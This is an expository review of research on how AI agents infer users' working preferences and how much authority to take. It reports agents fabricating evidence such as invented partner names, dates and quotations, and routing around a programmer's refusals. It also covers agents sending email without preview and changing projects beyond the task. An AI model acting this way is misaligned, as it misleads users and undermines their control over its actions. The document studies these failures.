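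The agent can often learn enough without opening any files. With the old password file, it can see from the name that the file probably holds settings for a live system, and a search by name would show that there is no other copy. Together, these are a good reason to leave the file alone. If the agent is still unsure, it can delete the obvious rubbish and mention the file to its owner, who loses nothing by keeping it another day.

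## Preferences about how the work is carried out

Suppose Ines's agent recommended a €95 fare to Vienna, and she replied, "That isn't the real price. I always take a bag." Her complaint was about one flight, but the agent could include the bag fee whenever it compares fares for her. Process preferences like this one, as Yang and Liu describe them, can govern the evidence used to support a claim, the depth of analysis, the order of steps, the method, and the format of the finished work.

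A process preference concerns how the agent does work it is allowed to do, while a limit preference concerns what it must avoid. The process is easier to see in research and writing than in a booking. For example, an analysis that starts from who uses a product reads differently from one that starts from market shares.

### How much agents differ

Song and colleagues studied how agents differ when several approaches are reasonable. Three team members and three language models read 408 records of agents doing open-ended everyday tasks and proposed 716 differences, which the team merged into 23 axes. Each axis has a definition, a set of labels and a rule for choosing a label. The table matches five axes to the things a process preference can govern.

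| What the preference governs | On the Munich trip | Axis | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Link every price to the airline's own page | How visibly the answer credits its sources | None, named, linked, comprehensive |
| Depth | One sentence on why this hotel | How much reasoning supports the result | None, brief, thorough |
| Order | Look up current fares before suggesting anything | When the agent searches the web | Before its first substantive answer, after it, both, never |
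| Method | Recalculate the total cost before recommending a flight | How the agent checks its first result | With a tool, with visible working, claimed but not shown, no visible check |
| Form of delivery | An itinerary she can forward as it is | How much practical help comes with the answer | None, brief directions, step by step, ready to use |

Some of the other axes concern communication, such as when the agent asks questions.

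Song and colleagues then had 18 models do 86 new tasks three times each. GPT and Gemma models often finished without running any code, while Claude and Qwen models often ran code both before and after their first substantive answer. When a fact was missing, most GPT and Claude models stated what they had assumed, but Qwen's and Google's models more often made an assumption without mentioning it. For example, a traveller without a car could book a hotel based on a model's travel plan and learn only later that the model had assumed she had one.

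These habits are fairly stable across tasks. 80% of the time, a model's profile from only nine tasks was closer to its own profile from the remaining tasks than to any other model's. Asking a model about its habits is much less reliable. When 14 models answered a questionnaire about their typical behaviour, their answers matched their most frequent behaviour on 51% of the axes, compared with 33% for random answers. Someone who picks an agent is therefore also picking a default way of working, probably without knowing what it is. The agent then has to learn where that person wants something different.

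### Finding the standard in a correction

Early research on this used writing assistants. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set up a task called PRELUDE. In each round $t$ the agent writes a draft $y_t$, the user edits it into $y'_t$, and the agent tries to keep the total amount of editing low:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(y_t, y'_t)$$

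Here $\Delta$ counts the pieces of text that the user inserted, deleted or replaced. This paper also introduced CIPHER, which CLIPR beat on household tasks. After a substantial edit, CIPHER asks a language model which preference would explain the change, and stores the answer with a description of the document. For the next document, it looks up the most similar past cases and combines their preferences. In the tests, GPT-4 played a user who wanted bullet points for encyclopaedia pages and emojis for summaries of scientific papers, and the agent had to work out the type of each document. CIPHER's output needed less editing than that of the alternatives.

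A single guess from a single edit tends to be too general. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, added three steps:

1. The agent redoes the task using its guess, compares the attempt with the user's version, and revises the guess up to three times.
2. It splits compound preferences into parts, so that a mistake about emojis does not also discard a correct guess about tone.
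3. It scores each part against the user's past examples, from −2 (strongly contradicted) to +2 (strongly confirmed). It drops a part whose average is below 0.25, but only after checking at least two examples.

PREDICT did 41.0% better than CIPHER on a revised version of the writing tasks. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found that PRELUDE's measure of whether an agent had the right preferences correlated only weakly (below 0.5) with the amount of editing, partly because the amount of editing can vary widely between drafts that follow identical preferences. So if Ines edits her agent's drafts less than she used to, that is weak evidence that it has learned her preferences.

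When users explain a correction in words, the agent has more information, but it can still infer the wrong preference. Yang and Liu found this with the user who wanted product analyses to look at who uses a product and how. The plan that the user corrected had dealt with market shares and the credibility of data sources. When three models summarised the user's preference from the conversation, all three recorded a preference for real data and credible sources, and none kept the user's sentence about people and usage. Given its summary six weeks later, DeepSeek V4 Flash graded the credibility of the numbers and scored no better on the user's actual preference than it had with no memory.

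*Inferring the Unspoken*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues, treats inferring a preference and acting on it as separate problems. Its benchmark has 290 preferences about household tasks in a simulator. Of these, 75 concern details of a single action, such as how full to fill a cup. Another 135 concern choices and placement, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge, and 80 concern the order of steps, such as wiping a surface before putting things on it. The preferences about order are most clearly about how the work is carried out, while those about placement are closer to preferences for a result.

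An agent sees three unlabelled demonstrations of the person's behaviour, then gets a vague instruction in a new scene. The table gives the error of one model, GPT-5.5, working from text logs. The error is the number of actions one would have to add, remove or replace to correct its plan. Correct plans average about 16 actions for placement and 36 for order.

| What the model had when planning | Error, placement | Error, order |
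|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| Its own written guess at the preference | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| The correct preference | 0.1 | 9.8 |

With the correct preference, GPT-5.5 planned almost perfectly for placement, though long sequences remained hard. Writing down its own guess before planning closed 62% of the gap for placement and 78% for order. Much of this gain seems to come from thinking about preferences at all, since models also did much better when the researchers told them to infer the preference without writing it down.

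The demonstrations mattered far more for order than for placement. Without them, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 92% to 82% on placement preferences and from 78% to 19% on order preferences. Common sense is a good guide to where most people keep their eggs, but it is little help in predicting which chore a particular person does first.

Xu, Yang and colleagues also argue that a preference carries over to new rooms better once an agent has put it into words. Their evidence here is weaker. The strongest models given text logs lost less accuracy in a new room than the strongest model given video, but difficulty with the video could explain the difference just as well.

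Models are also better at using preferences than at acquiring them from conversations. In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) generated long histories of users working with agents, then asked 20 models about the users and how the agent should work with them. When given the right memories, the models answered 79% to 96% of the questions correctly. When they had to build and search their own memories, the average fell to 48% for open-weight models and 57% for proprietary ones.

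The models recorded only 8% to 24% of what the researchers thought they should. This measure probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because Kimi-K3 recorded 19% and still answered 75% of the questions correctly.

### Lasting standards and one-off requests

Ines clearly means "I always take a bag" to last and "Skip the seat fees, I'm in a hurry" to apply only today. Most corrections give no such clue. If she writes "add the train to the airport", she may want it in every comparison or only for Munich, where the airport is far from the city.

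For their benchmark, Yang and Liu had users sort their own conversations. The users kept corrections, requests and self-descriptions that supported a standard for future work. They left out fixes to factual errors, requests that applied only to the current task, and conclusions tied to one situation. An agent has to make the same distinctions without knowing what the user had in mind.

Counting how often a phrase recurs in a user's prompts has limited value for inferring preferences. *Promptile* (2026) collected 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and found that many of the prompts held no reusable preference. The participants also reworded their instructions until the output was good enough. One first asked for a narrative that newcomers could follow and ended up asking for "storytelling expression for academic settings". The participant's preference may have changed, or they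 may only have been looking for words that worked with that model.

An agent can wait for a second piece of evidence, as PREDICT does before it drops a guess. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), Huang, Du and Lan kept a rule about a developer only if messages from two different sessions supported it. In the Bayesian reading of corrections, a repeated correction is stronger evidence when it comes from a different task, because a one-off request could explain two corrections in the same task. The drawback is that the user has to correct the agent twice.

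*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to save users from repeating a correction. The system turns a single correction into an active rule if the user's words make clear what should change and where, for example in every task or only in one project. If either is unclear, the rule stays inactive. The system removes an existing requirement only when the user takes it back.

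Which approach is better depends on how much harm a wrong rule would do. If the agent adds bag fees once when they aren't needed, it wastes a few seconds. If it concludes from one remark that Ines wants three written quotes before every purchase, it could delay her work for days, so it should wait for more evidence or check with her.

### Whether the standard fits the new task

Ines asks the agent to book a flight for a colleague who travels with only a small backpack. Ines still has her standard about bag fees, but applying it here could make the agent reject the cheapest suitable fare. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes this kind of mistake, in which an agent applies something true of its user to another person or to a shared decision. *PairPref* (2026) isolates the problem by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation.

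An agent could decide whether to apply each stored preference before it starts work. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) instructs a model to mark every preference "Apply" or "Suppress", and then to answer using only those marked "Apply".

Too much caution about using a preference can also lower performance. Yang and Liu gave models a summary of a user's preference and told them either to follow it or to follow it only if it was relevant. The preference was relevant in every case, yet all three models scored lower with the conditional instruction, and Qwen-Max did no better than with no memory. The benchmark has no cases where the model should ignore the preference, so it can't measure how much caution would help in such cases.

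A user may also withdraw a preference. Suppose Ines gets a loyalty card that includes a free bag and tells the agent to stop adding the fee. If the agent deletes the rule, it may later come across the old complaint, or a paraphrase of it, and learn the rule again. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory that keeps the preference and marks it as withdrawn, so that the agent can recognise it and avoid relearning it.

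### Following the standard without inventing evidence

An agent can be given the right rule and still not follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues took 19 coding tasks from one developer's history, removed the developer's preferences from the instructions, and checked 29 points on which the developer had corrected agents before. Six models met 31.6% of these preferences with no memory of the corrections, 42.5% with a standard memory system that retrieves past corrections, and 55.0% with all the rules written out. Some agents acknowledged a correction or repeated the rule in their plan, but didn't apply it in the finished work.

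Compliance rose to 70.1% when the rules also specified where they applied and how to check them, and a checker examined the work. In larger tests with simulated users, these checks helped a lot on one set of tasks but added only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points in travel planning, where written rules had already cut violations to 14–17%. For a traveller like Ines, a clearly written rule may be nearly enough.

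Some habits are much harder to change than others. Song and colleagues told the model Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour on each axis, a demanding test. On average, the share of runs with the requested behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0%. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose to 98.4%, while citing sources throughout the answer rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%. The agent may have to do more research to satisfy a preference about evidence, whereas it can add symbols to any answer.

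Yang and Liu's benchmark, ProcessPrefBench, tests whether a standard from one conversation changes how a model does a later task. Its 66 cases come from three months of conversations between two knowledge workers and an assistant in a reading application. Each case pairs an earlier conversation with a different task from the same user, who doesn't repeat the standard. The researchers chose the relevant conversation in advance, so the models did not have to find it.

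A language model acting as judge scored each answer 0 if the preference was absent, 1 if it appeared only in places or on the surface, and 2 if it changed the reasoning, organisation, conclusion or delivery. Compared with no memory, access to the whole earlier conversation raised the average score by 0.204 points and a summary with an instruction to follow it added 0.244, but the difference between these two gains was not reliable. Even with the summary, the three models averaged only 0.66, 0.73 and 1.23 out of 2, which means much of their compliance was superficial.

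The case with the largest gain illustrates a score of 2. An investment analyst had told the assistant that she wanted to turn her scattered reading into reusable frameworks for judgement. Weeks later, she asked for the pros and cons of a fund in which local governments supplied 80% of the money and a company kept full control. Without memory, one model gave her a list of each. With the summary, it sorted the same facts under headings such as risk and incentives, and added conditions under which a judgement would reverse. The three models' average score on this case rose from 0.17 to 1.33.

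But the share of answers with fabricated evidence was also higher with memory, at 10.1% with the full conversation and 10.4% with the summary, compared with 5.8% without memory. In one case, the same analyst had told the assistant to give her a name instead of explaining how to look it up. She later asked which partner at a firm had led each of about fifteen investments. The material named only the founding partner and didn't link anyone to any investment. DeepSeek V4 Flash named a partner for every investment, with dates and quotations. In a second run, it named different partners for several of the same companies.

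*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes stored facts, which are evidence for the agent to reason with, from stored preferences, which are standing instructions. This distinction helps explain such failures. A standard can call for specific evidence but doesn't supply it, so an agent that has learned to include bag fees may make one up when an airline doesn't publish it, even though Ines would be better off with a gap in the table.

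The fabrication rates are uncertain. In a check of 30 answers, the judge found serious failures of some kind in 12, while the two human raters found them in four and three. The sample deliberately included many answers that the judge had flagged, so it can't give a corrected rate, but it suggests that the judge was too strict. The increase was largest for Qwen-Max with the summary, and GPT-4o showed no such increase.

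The results from these two users show that a preference from one real conversation can improve later work, and that an agent can learn the wrong preference or invent evidence to satisfy the right one. The gain from the summary also appeared for each user separately, at 0.194 and 0.429 points. However, the sample is too small to show how common such preferences are, or how large the gain would be for most people. One of them supplied 52 of the 66 cases, one was also an author of the paper, and both mostly did research and analysis. The confidence intervals describe only variation among these cases, so they can't be applied to other users.

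### When a personal record helps

An accurate record of how somebody likes to work may not help an agent do the work better. Huang, Du and Lan tested this on 206 real sessions between 13 developers and coding agents. They used about 80% of each developer's sessions to write a "skill", a text file of instructions that the agent reads before it starts. They then replayed the remaining sessions with a simulated developer and had a language model score how well the agent completed each task. They did this for five different splits of the data.

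| Instructions the agent had | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 65.3 |
| A skill from this developer's sessions | 67.6 |
| A skill from another developer's sessions | 67.8 |
| One skill from all the developers' sessions | 68.4 |

Only the shared skill was reliably better than no skill, and the differences among the three skills could be due to chance. Leaving a developer's own sessions out of the shared skill did not change that developer's results.

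The personal skills were mostly accurate. Two students checked a set of their claims and judged that nearly nine in ten had at least weak support in the developer's sessions. But the agents seem to have benefited mainly from advice that suits any developer, such as testing the code. The share of runs that reported a successful check rose from 43% without a skill to 59% with a personal skill and 57% with the shared one.

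Personal skills did help when the developer had done similar work often enough. In one split, 12 tasks had at least six related past sessions, and on these the personal skill scored 10.2 points higher than no skill and 5.7 points higher than the shared skill. On tasks with one to five related sessions, it did about as well as no skill and worse than the shared skill. Twelve tasks is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible because a rule can help only when the situation it describes comes up again.

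This was also a hard test for process preferences, because the score mostly reflected whether the agent completed the task. A developer who likes small, careful edits might be happier with the agent, but the score might not change.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, measured satisfaction as well. Their design pairs the coding agent with a second agent that models the user. The second agent's memory has three layers:

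- complete records of past sessions
- a summary of each session, with the user's aims and preferences
- an overall profile of the patterns that recur across sessions

The coding agent can consult the second agent during the work, and the second agent updates its memory afterwards. The full records are kept, so the second agent can reread the user's own words, which might have prevented the mistaken summaries in ProcessPrefBench.

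They tested the design on 500 programming problems with deliberately vague instructions, using simulated users whose profiles came from real developers' sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4, the paired agents solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for the coding agent alone. Some of this gain probably has little to do with process preferences. The simulated users knew details the agent needed, and some stopped answering if it asked too many questions, so an agent that knew how to approach a user could learn more about the problem.

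Simulated users rated the paired agents 3.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.57 for the coding agent alone and 3.09 for one that could search the raw records. The layered memory therefore outperformed raw history, unlike Yang and Liu's summaries. Yang and Liu's models received the one relevant conversation, while these agents had to find what mattered among 20 sessions.

The simulated users sometimes gave high ratings to failed work. In 44 such cases that the researchers read, the users mostly rewarded systematic investigation with clear reasoning, and in the rest they rewarded good communication and visible progress. People may value a good process too, though real developers might give lower ratings if their program still didn't run.

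Seventeen professional developers also used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions as written and another 12% after changes. The study had no comparison group, and some of the quoted suggestions, such as adding tests for a new function or keeping edits small, would suit most programmers. Together with the results for the shared skill, this evidence favours starting a new user's agent with ordinary good practice and adding personal standards as she corrects it.

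## How much people want an agent to decide alone

Ines is happy for her agent to hold a hotel room without asking, but she wants to decide on any purchase she can't cancel. An authority preference like hers allows such a purchase once the right person approves it, whereas a limit preference would rule it out.

### What a single level of autonomy merges

Researchers and developers often describe how much an agent decides as its level of autonomy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names five levels after the user's role, from operator to observer. It argues that developers can choose an agent's level deliberately, whatever its capabilities. A single scale is useful for comparing products, but it combines at least four things that a person may want to set separately.

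| Part | What it settles | On the Munich trip |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Who carries out the steps | The agent searches, fills in the forms and pays |
| Leadership | Who sets the direction and chooses the approach | Ines decides to fly, and the agent decides which sites to search |
| Approval | Whose consent a step needs before it happens | Her finance department has to agree to any fare above €500 |
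| Final decision | Who can settle the matter and overrule everyone else | Ines can still call off the trip after finance has agreed |

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar list: execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. Collaboration is how far the person stays involved, and authority covers approval and the power to overrule.

A person can have the power to approve each step an agent takes and still not control its approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe a programmer who refused several requests from the coding agent Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the programmer couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out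 a whole way of doing the task.

Users can also decide what to do while leaving the agent to decide most of how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to read about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and attribute each meaningful decision to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A single autonomy score would place a session with this split near the middle of the scale, close to one where the user and the agent shared both kinds of decision almost equally.

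### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one random scenario from each area. For each scenario, people rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Of the 2,601 ratings, 16.0% were 0 and 15.0% were 4. The table shows the areas with the highest and lowest average ratings, along with personal finance, which falls between them.

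| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

The average preference for help with personal finance is moderate partly because some people want a lot of help and others want little. An agent that gave everyone the average amount would suit neither group.

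The researchers then used a statistical model to look for factors that were associated with wanting more automation. The model accounted for the area of life, the person's background and each person answering nine times.

| Factor | Difference in desired automation, on the scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent, per point | +0.47 |
| Wanting the AI to lead, per point | +0.20 |
| Having used AI for this task before | +0.16 |
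| Expecting to save money, per point | +0.07 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, per point | −0.08 |
| Concern about privacy, per point | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Thinking the task needs collaboration, per point | +0.01 (not significant) |

The last row supports treating involvement and execution as separate. People wanted the AI to do about the same amount of a task whether or not they thought it needed a lot of collaboration. The result for privacy is more surprising, since privacy concern varied a great deal between areas. Perhaps people who worry about their data also trust the agent less, in which case trust would account for the effect of privacy concern.

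These are associations between answers that people gave within a few minutes of each other, so they can't show that raising trust would make someone delegate more. They are also of limited use to an agent, because it can't see trust, which is by far the strongest factor. It might know whether Ines has used AI to book travel before, but that is associated with a difference of only 0.16 points. General attitude to AI, income and politics did not reliably predict desired automation once the model accounted for the other factors, so a demographic profile is unlikely to help much either.

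People who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. One wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy, where the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the important decisions. People asked for help or collaboration in 66.2% of the 2,156 usable answers, for the AI to carry out the task in 48.0%, and for both in 25.6%. These shares varied by task. People asked the AI to carry out the task in 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments, and asked for help or collaboration in 91.9% of answers about support in emotional distress.

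Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person, though the researchers describe this preference as common. The question didn't ask about approval, so many people who want it may not have mentioned it. But asking an AI to "help" is weak evidence of wanting a veto. The survey also had no separate rating for authority, so it is better evidence that people want a mixture of AI work and human involvement than that they want to approve the important steps.

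### Mistakes and overstepped authority

People who are unhappy with an agent may object to the quality of its work or to its having acted at all. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) tried to distinguish these two objections. They had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files and send messages. The files were made up and the email went to a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

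| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to hand in for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students brought up that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the person accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission.

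One student told the agent to send the email once it was written but still expected it to stop before sending, in case there was something to add or remove. The student had delegated the execution but assumed they would keep the final decision. An agent that takes "write and send" literally would understandably get this wrong. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the schedule, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

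I find the main claim plausible, but the study doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the email's quality from the effect of sending it without a preview. The email also had the lowest success rating, so its quality may explain some of the drop in trust. The students had to name the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, which invites complaints even from satisfied students. They all did the tasks in the same order, with a version of the agent that sends emails without a preview. An experiment that varied both the quality of the email and whether the agent showed it first would better separate the two effects.

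Pochampally and colleagues also suggest that people want to be asked when an action is irreversible and other people will see it, rather than whenever the stakes are high. They point out that few students wanted the agent to ask first when it checked a graded assignment, the task with the highest stakes. But in that task the agent only recommended a file and didn't submit anything, so there was nothing to approve. The comparison shows that the students treated advice differently from action, though the researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways at once.

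### Which permissions programmers refuse

Programmers who use coding agents make this kind of decision many times a day, because the agent asks permission to run a command or change a file. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Nearly all participants (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than do other things. Most were also more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%) or had access only within clear bounds (81.3%). Most were less willing to let it delete files (69.2%) or do something that didn't fit the task (67.3%). The permissions participants would never grant included access to sensitive data (61.7%) and full administrative control of the machine (56.1%). The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, so people with strong views about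 permissions may be overrepresented.

Refusing to let an agent do something under any circumstances is closer to a limit than to an authority preference, though in practice there is no sharp line between the two. One interviewee questions requests to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deleting personally. The agent can propose a deletion, but this person decides whether to do it and carries it out.

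It matters whether an agent's action fits the task, because permission covers more than people mean to hand over. One programmer gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent stayed within its permissions but made decisions that nobody had given it to make. Similarly, when Ines gives her agent the company card to buy a ticket, the agent can also use it to book a better hotel, but she hasn't said that it may decide to.

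People also differ in how often they want to be asked. In the survey, 22.4% preferred a request each time to giving blanket permission, while 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

### What experienced users do

Usage logs show what people do when an agent is working for them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. At the time, the product asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.

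The same people seem to want the agent to decide both more and less. There are at least five explanations, some of which can be true together.

**Growing trust.** People who have seen the agent do well may stop checking each step. This explains the automatic approvals and fits the strong association with trust in the survey. But people who expect fewer mistakes should also interrupt less, so trust alone doesn't explain why experienced users interrupt more. They might do so if they take on harder work, since Anthropic found that people interrupt more on complex tasks.

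Anthropic favours the explanation that new and experienced users supervise agents differently. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much this explanation has to do by itself. Suppose people interrupt in a share $m$ of turns when they approve each action and a share $a$ when approval is automatic, that these shares are the same for new and experienced users, and that both types of session have equally many turns. Then

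$$0.8m + 0.2a = 0.05 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6m + 0.4a = 0.09$$

which gives $m = 0.01$ and $a = 0.21$. People would have to interrupt 21 times as often under automatic approval. Some increase is likely, because a user who sees no requests can't refuse one and has to interrupt instead. A difference this large seems less likely, so experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons as well. Interruption rates for each type of session would test this directly.

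New users approved each action partly because that was the product's default. Someone who wanted automatic approval from the first day may have taken weeks to find the setting. In the logs, that person would appear to want the agent to have more autonomy over time, even though their preference had not changed.

The default has since changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans run in auto mode from 14 August 2026 unless the user has fixed another setting. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. If most new users stay in auto mode, that will suggest that the earlier figure of 20% was due in large part to the old default. It won't prove it, because some people who would never have accepted unchecked actions may accept checked ones.

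**Fatigue.** People may stop reading permission requests because there are too many. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Part of the gap is because most individual commands are harmless. In an experiment, Anthropic replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, and 1,053 paid testers caught it only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making a case for its new default. Still, 33.6% of the programmers in the permission survey said they had become less careful about requests over time.

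Fatigue can make people switch to automatic approval without trusting the agent more. Fatigue doesn't easily explain why they also interrupt more, unless they are tired of approval requests but still watch the work.

**A changing mix of users.** The curves compare people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Anthropic published the analysis on 18 February 2026, and it covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. These users may have wanted automatic approval from their first week, while people who disliked it may have left or used the agent less.

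Anthropic (2026) reported in March that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a bare instruction, and more likely to work on it back and forth. One would expect the opposite if experience by itself made people want to delegate more. The company notes that early adopters may differ from later ones and that the data leave out people who stopped using Claude. The pattern also may not carry over to agents, since chatting about a draft is a different kind of work from having an agent run through a code base.

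Fatigue and growing trust should each reduce interruptions if nothing else changes, but interruptions went up, so the published figures count against the simplest versions of both explanations. The figures can't distinguish a new style of supervision from harder tasks or a different group of users, and they don't show how much of the rise in automatic approval came from the default. Following the same people over time would control for changes in who the users are. Randomly assigning new users different defaults would show how much the default matters.

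Even if interruptions were measured accurately, they would be a poor measure of how much people want an agent to decide alone. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only about 7% happened because the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or deploying the code. A language model assigned these reasons, so they are approximate, but many interruptions clearly have little to do with who should decide.

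Similarly, experts get more work out of each instruction. In the 400,000 sessions, a typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. The trend held when the company controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model. But the ratings of expertise depended partly on how precisely people gave directions, and a precise instruction lets an agent do more before it needs further input. The experts may have given clearer instructions without wanting the agent to decide more on its own.

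### Survey answers and usage logs compared

People wanted AI to do a whole task in only 15.0% of the survey answers, yet experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions. These figures measure different kinds of control. A programmer who turns on automatic approval no longer approves each step individually, but still chooses the task and can reject the plan or stop the agent. Both sources suggest that people care more about controlling the direction of the work than its individual steps. Survey respondents rated their wish for the AI to lead at 2.65 out of 5 on average. In the logs, users make most of the planning decisions and reject plans far more often than individual commands.

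The two sets of results differ more on attention. In the permission survey, 70.1% of programmers said they pay close attention to permissions, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully. The testers' results cast doubt on these answers, although the testers were different people in an artificial setting. Many people probably want the right to approve actions more than they want to review each request. Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may come from habit or a deadline.

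Survey answers can reveal wishes that no product yet satisfies, but people give them without having to live with the agent's interruptions. Logs record choices with real consequences, but only among the settings the product offers. If a product has one switch for all actions, a user who would let the agent edit files but not delete them has to pick the setting that annoys her less.

It would help to measure both the stated preferences and the behavior of the same people. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and studied the company's internal usage data. Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers to usage and found that the people who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take on more of their tasks in the next year. A study of decision-making authority could ask people which decisions they want to keep, then record which ones they make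 when the agent offers them.

So far, most of the evidence about behaviour comes from programming, where people can test an agent's work and often undo it. The students and the programmers both became more cautious when an action was hard to reverse. A programmer's habit of approving everything is therefore weak evidence about whether Ines wants her agent to buy a ticket she can't cancel.

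## How an agent predicts when to act and when to ask

When the agent is about to buy Ines a ticket she can't cancel, it can ask her first, which takes some of her attention, or buy the ticket and risk that she doesn't want it. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treated choices like this as a comparison of the options' expected values. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with the details filled in, whichever had the highest expected value.

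### Weighing a question against a mistake

An agent in the middle of a task usually has to choose between acting and asking. Let $q$ be the probability that the person would object to the action, $C$ the cost to her of a wrong action, and $K$ the cost of interrupting her. Acting costs $qC$ on average and asking costs $K$, so the agent should ask when

$$qC > K$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ines would object to an action, and answering a question takes her one minute. The agent should ask if fixing a mistake would take her more than ten minutes, because acting without asking would then take more than one minute of her time on average. If she would have to spend 50 minutes on the phone to an airline, the average is 5 minutes, so the agent should ask. If she would need only 3 minutes to swap one hotel booking for another, the average is 0.3 minutes, so the agent should go ahead.

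The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so a fixed rule such as "ask when less than 95% sure" can't be right for both. If asking takes one minute, the agent should ask before risking the 50-minute mistake when the chance of objection is above 2%, but before risking the 3-minute mistake only when it is above 33%.

This rule assumes that asking always prevents the mistake. If Ines notices the problem only a fraction $d$ of the time, asking is worthwhile only when $dqC > K$. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, testers caught a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. If Ines caught mistakes at that rate, a question about the 50-minute mistake would save her 0.68 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes to answer. When an agent asks about everything, people can start paying less attention to each question, which makes asking less useful.

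The rule also leaves out people's wish to decide for themselves. Most of the students whose agent emailed a professor thought the email was adequate or good, but they still wanted to see it before the agent sent it. If acting without permission harms a person by an amount $B$ even when the action turns out well, the agent should ask when $qC + B > K$. For the 3-minute mistake, asking is better if $B$ is above 0.7 minutes.

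### What the agent has to estimate

None of these quantities is written down anywhere, so the agent has to infer each of them.

| Quantity | What the agent must work out | Possible evidence | How the estimate can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of objection, $q$ | Whether she would reject this particular action | Her instructions, and her approvals, refusals and corrections in similar cases | She may have approved out of habit, or never faced a similar case |
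| Cost of a mistake, $C$ | The time, money and trust she would lose, and whether she could undo the action | Cancellation terms, backups, the list of recipients | The agent may not know what else depends on the thing it changes |
| Cost of interrupting, $K$ | What she is doing now, and how hard the question is to answer | Her calendar, the time of day, how she has responded before | A quick reply may mean an easy question or a careless answer |
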